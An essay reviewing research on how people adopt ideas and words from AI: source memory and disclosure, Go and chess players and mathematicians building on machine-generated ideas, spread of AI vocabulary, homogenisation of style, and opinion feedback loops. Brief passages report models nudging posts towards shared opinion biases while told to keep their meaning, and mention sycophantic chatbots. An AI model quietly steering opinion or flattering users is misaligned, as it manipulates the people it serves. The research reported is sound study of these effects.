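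A different view is that people make an idea their own by what they do with it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people make a desire more truly their own by identifying with it, and that how the desire arose matters little. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but his argument extends to ideas. Someone who has examined an idea, developed it and decided to stand by it has made it theirs, even if it came from a colleague or a machine. Eleven of Chen and Gero's participants said that ownership comes from thinking the content through, and some mentioned being able to defend it. One considered a text their own if they could answer any question about it.

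Existing rules combine these views. According to Draxler and colleagues, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors requires an author to contribute significantly to the conception of the work or the analysis of its data, draft the work or critically revise it, approve the final version and take responsibility for it. A researcher who analysed the data could therefore qualify even if the original idea came from someone else.

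A participant might say, a week later, that they came up with "resilient infrastructure" on their own. If both the phrase and the thought behind it came from the chatbot, the origin view implies that the participant wrote the sentence but has no claim to the idea, which explains what is wrong with their answer. But the origin view also credits the chatbot with an idea that thousands of people have expressed before. Participants had probably also heard or read most of the ideas they had "alone". If authorship requires an idea with no outside source, few people can claim authorship of anything they say about floods.

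The endorsement view avoids that difficulty, but the participant doesn't clearly meet its standard either. The researchers required a sentence about every idea, so writing one doesn't show that the participant believed in it. The case would be stronger if the participant had compared the idea with alternatives and argued for it at a town meeting. Even then, "I came up with it on my own" would be false, because endorsing an idea can make it one's own from then on but can't change where it came from.

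Forgetting where an idea came from can also make people's endorsement of it less sound, because people who think they worked it out themselves may believe they have already checked it. Researchers could test whether an endorsement is sound by showing people the chat log and asking whether they still stand by the idea. If they do, the mistake about its source did little harm. If they withdraw it, they were relying on reasoning they never did. Zindulka and colleagues did not ask this, so nobody knows how many of the 62 ideas people would have kept.

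*Owning what one did not make* (2026) separates three things that people often expect to go together: feeling that a work is one's own, feeling that one caused it, and being responsible for it. A person writing with AI might feel that an idea is theirs without having caused it. Someone who publishes a report on resilient infrastructure is responsible for its advice whether or not they feel it is theirs.

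### What disclosure rules can ask for

Some disclosure rules follow the origin view and ask writers which parts of a text came from AI. These rules depend on memory. Zindulka and colleagues point out that journals may ask about manuscripts drafted before the rule existed, and that courts may ask months after a lawyer filed a document. If the participants in their experiment had answered such a question honestly, they would have left out about 62% of the chatbot ideas that they remembered writing up themselves. They would also have credited the AI with 36% of their own ideas that they remembered writing up with its help.

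In *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* (2026), a medical author who typically revises a manuscript about 20 times says that after enough rounds of alternating with AI, a writer may no longer be able to tell which expressions were originally theirs.

Zindulka and colleagues conclude that disclosure can't depend only on intentions or memory. They suggest that writing software record which passages came from AI, and that writers save intermediate drafts and note where the underlying ideas came from. They also found that people remembered sources better when they had done both steps alone or both with AI, and recommend keeping the AI's role consistent. But someone who follows this advice by using AI for both steps may remember the source better but contribute less.

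Under a rule based on endorsement, writers would instead confirm that they have checked the content and take responsibility for it. They could do so truthfully without remembering where each idea came from. This may be enough for a safety manual, whose readers mainly need correct advice and someone accountable for it. It is not enough for a student essay, because a teacher wants to know what the student can think of unaided. It would also fail a committee that wants independent opinions from five people, if all five got the same idea from the same model and sincerely endorse it.

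Some people will be reluctant to share even good records of how they used AI. Some of the people Wei and colleagues surveyed were proud of work they had done with AI but hesitated to disclose that they had used it, because colleagues might assume the AI had done all of the work. Those who were cautiously open to disclosure generally preferred to describe how they had used AI rather than attach a simple label. An accurate description would need a record of the process, ideally with a dated note of the ideas they had before opening the chatbot, since a chat log won't show those.

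## Experts who adopt a machine's ideas after checking them

Go players, chess players and mathematicians have openly adopted ideas that apparently nobody had thought of before a machine produced them. They can test an idea more thoroughly than someone who takes the idea of resilient infrastructure from a chatbot, because a bad move tends to lose games and a false step ruins a proof. The chatbot user may never find out whether the idea was a good one.

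### Go after AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game in which players place stones to surround territory. Lee said its moves made him wonder whether the moves he knew were right. Other superhuman programs came out in 2017.

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves from professional Go games played between 1950 and 2021. They used only the first 60 moves of each game. For each move, the superhuman Go program KataGo-picked the best alternative and estimated the player's chance of winning after either move. A move that gave the player a chance 3 percentage points lower than KataGo's choice scored 97 out of 100. The average score changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory.

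The researchers measured novelty by finding the first move at which each game differed from every earlier game in the database. If a game's first nine moves had been played before but nobody had followed them with its tenth, it scored 60 minus 10, or 50. Novelty should fall over time on this measure because the record of past games keeps growing. It did fall for decades, but rose after the programs appeared.

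The new moves also got better. Before 2016, the first new move in a game was on average about 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards the gap was about 0.09 points, because new moves had improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60.

Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether players had simply memorised the programs' moves, which would count as new the first time a person played them. When they left out the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the quality of the rest still rose. Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, even though 99% of games had become unique by move 21. Players also gave better replies when an opponent had just departed from KataGo's choice, which would have interrupted any memorised sequence. The rise in novelty hardly changed when the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between AI players, dated just before AlphaGo's victory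 so that copying one would not count as novel.

These tests rule out the simplest kind of copying, but a player could still have memorised KataGo's second choice or a move from another program. Go players also learn short sequences for one corner of the board, which they can reuse in a game that is otherwise new. A player who reuses a machine's sequence this way has still taken an idea from the machine, but has to judge whether it suits the rest of the position.

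There was no comparison group of professionals who had never seen a superhuman program, so the best evidence that the programs caused the change is its timing. Using KataGo as the judge may also have favoured players who adopted a style like KataGo's.

Competition could partly explain why novelty rose among Go players, while people who brainstormed with chatbots mostly ended up with ideas that were more alike. A Go player gains little from an opening that every opponent has also studied, but someone listing uses for a tyre loses nothing if a stranger lists the same ones.

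### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Go players had to work out for themselves why the programs' moves were good. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract ideas from the chess program AlphaZero and teach them to people. AlphaZero had learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games.

AlphaZero's neural network converts a chess position into thousands of numbers before it evaluates possible moves. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a set of weights on these numbers. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. To find the weights, they compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero preferred with worse sequences it had considered. They looked for the smallest set of weights that gave the preferred sequence at least as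 high a score at every step:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here v is the list of weights, and z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's numbers at step t of the preferred and the worse sequence. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the weights' sizes, pushes most weights to zero, which keeps the concept simple. If the plan was to prevent something, the inequality was reversed. The researchers used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since these were more likely to involve something AlphaZero had learned late in training.

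Most of the resulting candidates were useless, because they described a single position or something chess players already knew. The researchers therefore tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions involving the concept. They trained it on examples and tested it on new positions, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. To remove familiar ideas, they then checked whether each remaining concept was easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from top-level human games, which eliminated 27.1% of the rest. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both tests.

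Four grandmasters then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts. Each attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Answers counted as correct if they matched AlphaZero's moves. The grandmasters' scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. Together, that works out to 13 correct answers out of 52 before studying the calculations and 24 out of 52 after.

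In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it further along the same diagonal, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king so much that in one continuation White could safely give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. After studying the calculations, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" and explained which of Black's plans it spoiled. The grandmaster had solved none of the first four puzzles on the concept but solved two of the four new ones.

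Some of the teaching failed. Another concept involved valuing space over material. A grandmaster who had found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle rejected its move in a later one because Black could keep extra material. Grandmasters also often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles but chose a different one, apparently having learned to see the idea but not to trust it enough to play it.

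The gains are promising, but the study had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's calculations, and the final puzzles may have been easier than the first ones. One player improved by only one puzzle. Schut and colleagues also did not test whether the grandmasters later used the concepts in their own games.

### A paper in which people explained the AI's ideas

In mathematics, language models have begun to produce the central idea of some papers, which people then check and explain. One example is *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026).

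Suppose a company wants to connect a hundred villages by cable and knows what each possible link would cost. A *minimum spanning tree* is the cheapest set of links that connects them all. Computers can find one easily, but computer scientists wanted to know how quickly a computer can be guaranteed to find one. Their goal was *linear time*, in which doubling the number of possible links roughly doubles the number of steps.

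Researchers already had a linear-time method that relied on random choices. The best method without randomness was slower by a factor that grows so slowly that it would stay below five for any network anyone could build. *Linear-Time Pointer-Machine Algorithms for Path-Evaluation Problems on Trees and Graphs* notes that computers could already check a proposed tree in linear time without randomness, though nobody knew whether they could find one that fast without it.

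Khanna, Putterman and Song's algorithm settles what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls "a huge open problem for decades". He says his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, spent about two years on it. He quotes the three researchers' statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They say their own part was to verify the argument carefully, then simplify and clarify it.

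In Hayes's model of writing, the AI was the proposer, and the three researchers mainly evaluated its ideas and improved how they were expressed. Researchers usually benefit from claiming ideas as their own, so a statement crediting the AI is fairly believable. People still supplied the problem, which computer scientists had posed long before language models existed.

Other papers describe a more even division of work. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026), on a related problem, states that its authors developed the ideas behind two theorems "through discussions with ChatGPT-6 Astra". *Constructive Arboricity in Almost-Linear Time for Dense Graphs* (2026) lists the sections that AI "materially affected", and its authors take full responsibility for the paper. These statements cover where the ideas came from and who vouches for them. The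 authors wrote them while the work was recent, so the statements depend less on memory than answers given months later would.

### Ideas that mathematicians reused

Mathematicians can accept a theorem without adopting the idea behind it. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026) already cites the spanning-tree paper, but a citation alone doesn't show that anyone has adopted its ideas. Better evidence comes from cases where people restated an AI's idea, changed it and applied it to other problems.

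*Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) presents a method "suggested from output of GPT-5.4 Pro". A set of whole numbers is *primitive* if no number in it divides another, as with 4, 6 and 9. Mathematicians measure the size of such a set by adding up 1/(a log a) for every number a in it. In 1966 Paul Erdős and two colleagues conjectured that if all the numbers are very large, the total can't be much more than 1. Before the 2026 paper, the best limit was about 1.399, proved by Jared Duker Lichtman.

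The new method starts with a number and repeatedly divides it by a randomly chosen factor. From 12, it divides by 3 with probability log 3/log 12, or 44%, and by 2 or 4 with probability log 2/log 12, or 28% each. The probabilities add up to 1 because 12 is 3 × 2 × 2, so log 12 is log 3 + log 2 + log 2. One possible chain is 12, 4, 2, 1.

Each number in a chain divides all the earlier ones, so a primitive set can contain at most one of them. The chances of the chain landing on each member of the set therefore add up to at most 1. With suitable starting numbers, this limits the size of the set and proves the conjecture.

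The eight mathematicians confirmed the proof and developed its method further. They named the chain, noticed that many older proofs had implicitly used a version that always divides by the largest prime factor, and explained why the random version works better. They then used the method to prove another conjecture from 1966 and a revised form of one that specialists had seen as a "master theorem" for the area. The method also gave a shorter proof of a conjecture that Lichtman, one of the eight, had been the first to prove, so he helped to replace his own argument with one based on a model's suggestion. AI assisted with several of these results too.

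In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved another of Erdős's conjectures. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points on a suitable square grid give slightly more than n pairs, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) pairs, where ε is a fixed number above zero.

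Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, call their version of the proof "human-digested". The grid corresponds to a simple system of numbers, and the new step was to use increasingly complicated systems as the number of points grows. The AI's original argument used many prime numbers and had to balance them against another quantity. After reading it, Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians, realised that a single prime was enough. The group concluded that this part of the argument had been "unnecessarily subtle".

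In their simplified version, ε is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. The number of points would need about 5 × 10³⁶ digits before n^ε reached 2. This was enough to disprove the conjecture but left much room for improvement. Sawin gave an explicit bound in a separate paper, and one day after OpenAI's announcement someone asked on MathOverflow what the true exponent is. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) continues that work and cites both Sawin's paper and the forum discussion.

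These examples show that experts can adopt a machine's ideas, but not how often they do. When mathematicians try a model's suggestion and it doesn't work, they rarely publish a paper about it.

### Checking compared with fluency

The writers in the social media experiment judged suggestions by whether they agreed with them, and fluent prose made them more willing to accept. Experts in games and mathematics have other standards to apply:

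| | A move in Go or chess | A mathematical proof | A suggested sentence in an essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a person can check | Whether it leads to a better position | Whether every step follows | Whether they agree with it and the facts are right |
| Who can check it | Strong players, or a program | Specialists, or proof-checking software | Anyone for agreement, but facts may take research |
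| What happens if it is wrong | An opponent can exploit it | The proof fails | Often nothing |

A careful writer could look up the research on loneliness, but accurate facts would not show whether the essay gives the topic too much space.

In mathematics, too, an idea can succeed without fluent writing. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, computers can't efficiently get even slightly closer to the best answer than a standard method does. OpenAI also released a version of the proof for Lean, software that checks every logical step of a proof written in a formal language.

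In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson quotes messages from Moshkovitz, who had worked for many years towards proving this conjecture. She called the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help" and said its citations were often irrelevant and confusing. She described its central construction as "alien craziness", but thought there was a lot to learn from it. A writer would probably have immediately rejected an essay suggestion this badly written.

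An AI's fluency can still affect how people understand such a proof. When Moshkovitz asked Astra to state some of the construction's key properties, it assembled them from claims scattered throughout the paper. The Lean certificate covers the formal proof but not a chatbot's explanation of it, so a reader could get a clear but mistaken idea of why the theorem is true, and would have to work through the argument to discover the mistake.

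In games, checking an idea with a program has a different weakness, because the program can be wrong. Schut and colleagues cite research suggesting that carefully altered positions can mislead AlphaZero. A grandmaster who can follow a line of play to a winning position has independent grounds for adopting the idea. One who accepts a move only because the program rates it highly is relying on the program's general record. That may be sensible, but it gives no protection in the positions the program misjudges.

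### Understanding and credit

When Aaronson wrote about the Unique Games proof in October, people seemed to have understood almost none of the hundreds of results OpenAI had released with it. Software could confirm a theorem before anyone could explain it. Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, was originally 17.4 million lines of Lean. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Claude later cut it to 76,000. A shorter formal proof is easier to work with, but someone still has to find the idea in it before other mathematicians can apply that idea elsewhere.

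Moshkovitz suspects that the Unique Games Conjecture may have another proof, based on a more natural construction. A second proof could make it easier to see why the theorem is true, though it would not make the theorem more certain. She also imagines a future that is "heavenly" for mathematicians with vision and creative ideas, because AI could help check those ideas and carry them out. People would again supply the ideas in that future, whereas AI supplied them for the spanning-tree paper.

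Donald Knuth, a pioneer of computer science, had spent weeks on a problem in graph theory when Claude Opus 4.6 found a solution in about an hour. According to cusy's *Don Knuth names his latest work after Claude.ai*, Knuth wrote the formal proof himself, generalised the solution to 760 "Claude-like" ones, and credited the model by calling the paper *Claude's Cycles*.

Alon and colleagues attribute their main theorem to OpenAI's model, but say the argument depends crucially on ideas that "may, at least in retrospect, be attributed to" several earlier mathematicians. Class field towers, the sequences of number systems that the proof relies on, had been used for decades in coding theory and sphere packing, but using them on this problem was new. Most experts had probably believed the conjecture, so they would have had little reason to look for a counterexample.

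Whether an idea is "new to everyone" is a matter of degree, and checking this is different from checking that the idea is correct. The proof checker Lean can confirm that a proof works, but not whether someone had the same idea in 1975. Alexeev and colleagues say only that previous work "seems to have" overlooked their method since a paper by Erdős in 1935. Specialists can judge whether an idea is new because they know the literature well, but they can still miss an old or obscure source.

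### What a proof can't settle

Lean can check a proof that a spanning-tree algorithm runs in linear time, but not whether the problem was worth two years of Moshkovitz's work. The improvement makes almost no practical difference to a cable company. Computer scientists cared about it because they wanted to know whether randomness was necessary.

AI results can also change which questions people ask. Before May 2026, work on unit distances centred on whether Erdős was right. Within a day of the announcement of the model's result, mathematicians were discussing how large the exponent could be. They chose that question themselves, and it is a reasonable one, but the model's result made it the obvious one to ask next.

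Beliefs about unsolved problems can shift in the same way. Aaronson was 97% confident that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that computers can quickly check the answers to some problems that they can't quickly solve. He lowered this to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic disproved a related hypothesis, then raised it to 96% in November when both companies proved an algebraic version of the conjecture. The theorems are certain, but experts who accept the proofs could still judge differently how much, if at all, they should change their confidence in P ≠ NP.

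In *TCS, AI, and the Adults in the Room*, a guest post on the blog Rambling on Graphs, Canonne (2026) urges senior theoretical computer scientists to decide which values they want to preserve. He asks whether their purpose is to create knowledge for its own sake, share it with society, train students or solve practical problems. If a department asked a chatbot to rank these aims, it would probably receive a well-written argument. Its members could check any facts in the argument, but they would have to judge the ranking by their own values, which the argument might have influenced.

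## How adopted ideas and words spread and return to the models

People who adopt an idea from a language model can pass it on to others who have never used one. What they write and say may also become training data for later models. Researchers have mostly looked for these effects by tracking words, which are much easier to count than ideas.

### AI-favoured words on web pages and in podcasts

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues at Pew Research Center (2026) used detection software to look for AI writing in almost half a million English-language web pages. Of 10,000 pages they collected at random in July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was over a third, but that figure covers only pages with a publication date in their code, which make up 10% to 15%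 of each sample. The software also flagged about 1% of .com pages collected before ChatGPT existed, so some of the 10% are probably false alarms.

Words and phrases that models favour have become more common too. A set of 27, including "delve", "pivotal" and "tapestry", rose from about 12 uses per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 26 in early 2026. But these counts can't show whether people have changed how they write. If models overuse "delve" and a third of recent pages contain AI text, the word will become more common even if no human writer has picked it up.

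Unscripted speech avoids this problem, because nobody can paste a chatbot's answer into a live conversation. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) therefore looked for 34 AI-associated words in conversational podcasts about technology and science. The words are fairly formal, so people would not normally use them much in casual talk.

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, began with 1.4 million podcast episodes. They trained software to recognise spontaneous speech from features such as hesitations and filler words, and kept 824,634 episodes. To find out which words ChatGPT uses more often than people do, they had its models polish texts that people had written before its release, then compared word counts in the original and polished versions. "Delve" was at or near the top of the list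 of these words.

The researchers also had to estimate how often people would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never existed. They used a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of other words that ChatGPT does not favour. They chose the weights so that the mix's frequency rose and fell with that of "delve" before ChatGPT's release, and used the mix's frequency after the release as the estimate.

Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above the estimate (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). The share was about 32% above the estimate in education podcasts and 31% in business podcasts, but only 9% in a sample of all categories, and it was slightly below the estimate in sports. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common and 8 less common, though only 13 of the increases and 2 of the decreases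 were statistically clear. When the researchers repeated the analysis with earlier, false release dates, they found no comparable change.

The rise in "delve" did not last. In the six months to April 2026, the latest in the data, the word was 15% less common than expected in science and technology podcasts and 35% less common than expected in the sample of all categories. By then, many people had learned to recognise "delve" as an AI word, and newer models used it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" were still more common than expected.

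The podcast data don't show whether a speaker got a word from ChatGPT, from an article or from another guest. Yakura and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, people described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 people had noticed anything about its vocabulary. The effect was similar in size to what researchers have found when two people talk, so the chatbot's influence may be unusual only in how many people talk to the same one.

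### Why a word is weaker evidence than an idea

New words could spread easily even where new opinions do not, because people can start using a word without agreeing with anything. Someone who says "delve into the figures" instead of "look into the figures" has not changed their mind, whereas a writer who accepts a suggestion about loneliness usually has to agree with it. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that the spread of AI vocabulary is not evidence that people let models make decisions for them.

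The fall in "delve" could also mislead us about whether people drop ideas they get from AI. People could avoid the word because they had learned to associate it with ChatGPT. A familiar argument about social media has no such association, so people who picked it up from a chatbot would not have that reason to drop it.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested more directly for changes in what people believe, using Metaculus, a website where people estimate the chances of future events. Spiro had three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, answer 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. The models tended to make the same mistakes, with an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. People who consult different models may therefore still end up with similar errors.

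To see whether forecasters had absorbed these errors, Spiro examined 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but also towards the truth, and the models' answers were often right. After Spiro adjusted for this, the crowd had moved about 2% of the way towards the models' answers, and the result was compatible with anything from no influence to about 7%.

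This is weak evidence that beliefs don't spread from models to people. Spiro compared the crowd's last forecast before November 2022 with its first after the start of February 2023. ChatGPT was then only two months old, and none of the three models he tested had been released. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them.

Spiro also found that the crowd's errors before ChatGPT followed a similar pattern to the models', with a correlation of 0.87 across five subject areas. Five areas are too few to be sure, but it would make sense if models had learned these errors from people. In that case, people would be getting their own biases back from the models, which could still do harm if the biases came back stronger.

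### More uniform style, mostly the same content

*Homogenisation* is easier to measure in style than in belief. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues examined about 778,000 Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026). They scored the complexity of each text's writing and tracked the spread of scores from month to month.

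After ChatGPT's release, this variation declined in all three collections. In the stories and abstracts, changes in the amount of AI-written text helped to predict later changes in variation. The news articles showed no reliable link, perhaps because editors already enforce a house style. The abstracts were already growing more alike before ChatGPT, but their variation declined faster afterwards. As with the web pages, AI wrote some of the texts, so the decline does not show that people's own styles have converged.

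The researchers then had three models polish 1,000 stories and 1,000 abstracts that people had written before ChatGPT. In most cases, polishing significantly reduced the variation in the texts' complexity, by 21% to 50%. The largest drop came when Llama 3 rephrased the stories. When Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, the variation rose, though not significantly.

The polished texts kept most of their content, and 87% of them scored above 0.95 out of 1 for similarity in meaning to the original. A text can score this high and still misstate the writer's position, because changing a few words can reverse an argument, as in the student essay on self-driving cars.

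Polishing also removed clues about the writer. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to guess writers' traits from their original texts, then tested them on the polished versions. For political affiliation, the score fell from 0.66 to 0.59, compared with 0.49 for random guessing, and the classifiers became more likely to mistake Republicans for Democrats. The loss of some clues might be welcome, for example if it kept an employer from guessing an applicant's age, but it would hinder a psychologist looking for signs of distress.

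The models in that study are now old, but newer ones have a similar effect. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) reports that when Claude Sonnet rewrote personal stories, variation fell in 45 of 58 features of style. Gemini 3.1 Pro had nearly as strong an effect, and GPT-5.4 a weaker one. Texts became more alike even when the models had instructions to preserve the writer's voice.

Polishing can also shift opinions in the same direction. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, told nine models to improve social media posts on contested subjects without changing their meaning. On average, Google's Gemma 3 made posts more favourable on every subject except atheism, where it made them less favourable. The other models mostly had similar biases. A shared bias will not cancel out across a whole website, as it might if each user's tool shifted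 posts in a different direction.

### How a model can enlarge a small bias

A model that learns a bias from people may return it at a different strength. Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, using a task with known right answers. Fifty people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces, for half a second per set, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

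The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers. When they tested it on new sets, half of which were again sadder, it answered "more sad" 65% of the time.

The network enlarged the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. If 53 out of 100 answers are "more sad" and nothing in the pictures helps to predict which ones, the best strategy is to predict "more sad" every time, which will be right 53% of the time. When the researchers trained the network on random answers with this slight imbalance, it answered "more sad" for every set. When they trained it on correct answers, with just enough switched to create the same imbalance, its bias stayed at three percentage points.

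Next, 50 new people judged sets of faces alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. In the following 300 trials, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer to the same set, and could then change theirs. Glickman and Sharot focused mainly on the first answers. "More sad" rose to 56.3% of these on average, and to 61.4% in the last of six blocks. People had not yet seen the network's answer to the set, so they could not have been copying it and must have learned the network's tendency.

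A similar chain made up only of people did not enlarge the bias. After seeing the first group's answers, a second group answered "more sad" for 54.8% of new sets, a rate not significantly different from the first group's. A third group saw the second group's answers, and its share of "more sad" answers rose only from 50.6% to 51.5%. People changed their answers in 11% of disagreements with another person, compared with 33% of disagreements with the network.

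To find out why the network had more influence, the researchers switched the labels. By the last block, "more sad" answers rose to 55.3% when people thought the network's answers came from another person, and were at 54.6% when they thought human answers came from AI. Both the network's stronger bias and people's beliefs about AI seem to have mattered.

Learning from a machine can also help people. In another task, people estimated what percentage of dots were moving right. Their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points after they worked with an accurate algorithm, whereas a biased algorithm raised their estimates. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the two influenced them about equally.

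Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, an image generator. When they asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed white men. After seeing these pictures, people asked to pick the likely financial manager from six faces chose a white man 38% of the time, up from 32% before. A comparison group who looked at abstract patterns showed no such increase.

These experiments followed only one cycle of the loop. The researchers did not train a second network on the answers of people the first had made more biased, or test whether the bias lasted. People who see faces for half a second also have very little information to judge by, so they may defer to a machine more than they would on a subject they know well.

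### The lock-in model

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) worked out mathematically what could happen if such a loop kept running. They use *lock-in* to mean that a belief has become dominant and very hard to change.

Their model has N agents that all estimate the same unknown number. One is a language model, and the other N − 1 are people who talk to it but not to each other. In every round, each agent makes its own measurement, with some random error. Each person also sees the language model's estimate, and the language model receives each person's estimate.

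Agents combine these beliefs according to how confident they are. Confidence here means precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the estimate, so a smaller likely error means more confidence. Each agent's total confidence in the next round is

qᵢ(t+1) = pᵢ(t+1) + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ qⱼ(t)

where pᵢ is the confidence from agent i's own measurements, qⱼ is the total confidence of another agent, and wᵢⱼ is how much agent i trusts that agent. A trust of 1 means treating the other agent's belief as equal to one's own, and 0.15 means counting it at 15% of its claimed strength. The language model's trust in each person is λ₁, and each person's trust in the language model is λ₂.

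Adding up confidence like this is correct if the sources are independent, but in this model they are not. Suppose a person tells the language model that the number is about 40. The language model moves its estimate towards 40 and reports it back. The person takes this as separate confirmation and becomes more confident, although it partly reflects their own earlier opinion. The language model then learns from the person's increased confidence.

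If the language model starts with one unit of confidence, each of the other N − 1 participants, all people, adds λ₂ units to their own confidence. The language model then weights each person's added confidence by λ₁, so after one round trip the original unit has become (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units. If this is more than 1, the returning confidence grows with every round trip.

With 101 agents and both trusts at 0.15, each round trip multiplies confidence by 100 × 0.15 × 0.15, or 2.25, so one unit of confidence becomes about 58 after five round trips. With 11 agents and the same trusts, the multiplier is only 0.225. All the later echoes together then add about 0.29 units, which makes the agents somewhat overconfident but does no lasting harm.

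In both cases, new measurements add the same amount of confidence every round. Below the threshold, they eventually outweigh the echoes, and everyone's estimate approaches the truth. Above it, the echoes grow exponentially, so the random errors in the earliest measurements count far more than anything the agents learn later. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then never converges on the true value.

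"False" here means only that the final estimate will not be exactly right. The proof does not show that it will be badly wrong. If a hundred people contributed to the early measurements, many of their errors would cancel out and the estimate could be quite close. The more worrying result is that the group becomes ever more certain and can no longer correct whatever error remains.

### Simulated people and real chat logs

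Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with language models in place of people. The 100 agents, all run on GPT-4.1-Nano, each began with an opinion on a topic from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, such as whether population decline is good for young people. In each round, an "authority" run on the same model summarised all the agents' opinions, and the agents consulted it and then updated their opinions. The agents treated the authority as an expert, but it had only their opinions to draw on.

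On all four topics, the agents' opinions converged near one extreme. On one topic, the average rose from near the middle of a scale from 0 to 1 to around 0.9 after 200 rounds. Simple averaging would have left it near the middle, so the language model must have pushed opinions in one direction, either when it summarised them or when it played the agents.

People probably would not behave like these agents. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) recorded how 391 people in the UK changed their opinions after reading Reddit comments, then had six models imitate each person. The models chose neutral positions too often and changed their opinions more often than people did, though by smaller amounts. They also failed to predict which comments people would find convincing. Over 200 rounds, many small changes could make the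 agents converge where real people, who keep their opinions more often, would not.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of conversations from a website that offered free access to OpenAI's models. They removed messages that seemed to come from automated programs, then extracted the concepts people mentioned and measured how diverse those concepts were. They were most interested in concepts related to morality, politics and religion.

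Over the year of data, the diversity of these concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. The website switched to a newer version of a model three times during that period. On the researchers' main measure, the trend in diversity turned downwards each time, but other measures gave less consistent results for the third switch. An analysis of the most active 1% of users pointed to a decline on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

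Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why diversity dropped. Even if the new versions caused the drop, that would not show a feedback loop. A new version could narrow what people talk about without learning anything from earlier users, or people might bring different tasks to it. The study also measured which subjects people mention, not what they believe.

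### How much depends on the assumptions

The lock-in result depends on people not recognising their own opinions when a model repeats them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes the same mistake in a single user, who treats a sycophantic chatbot's examples as independent evidence.

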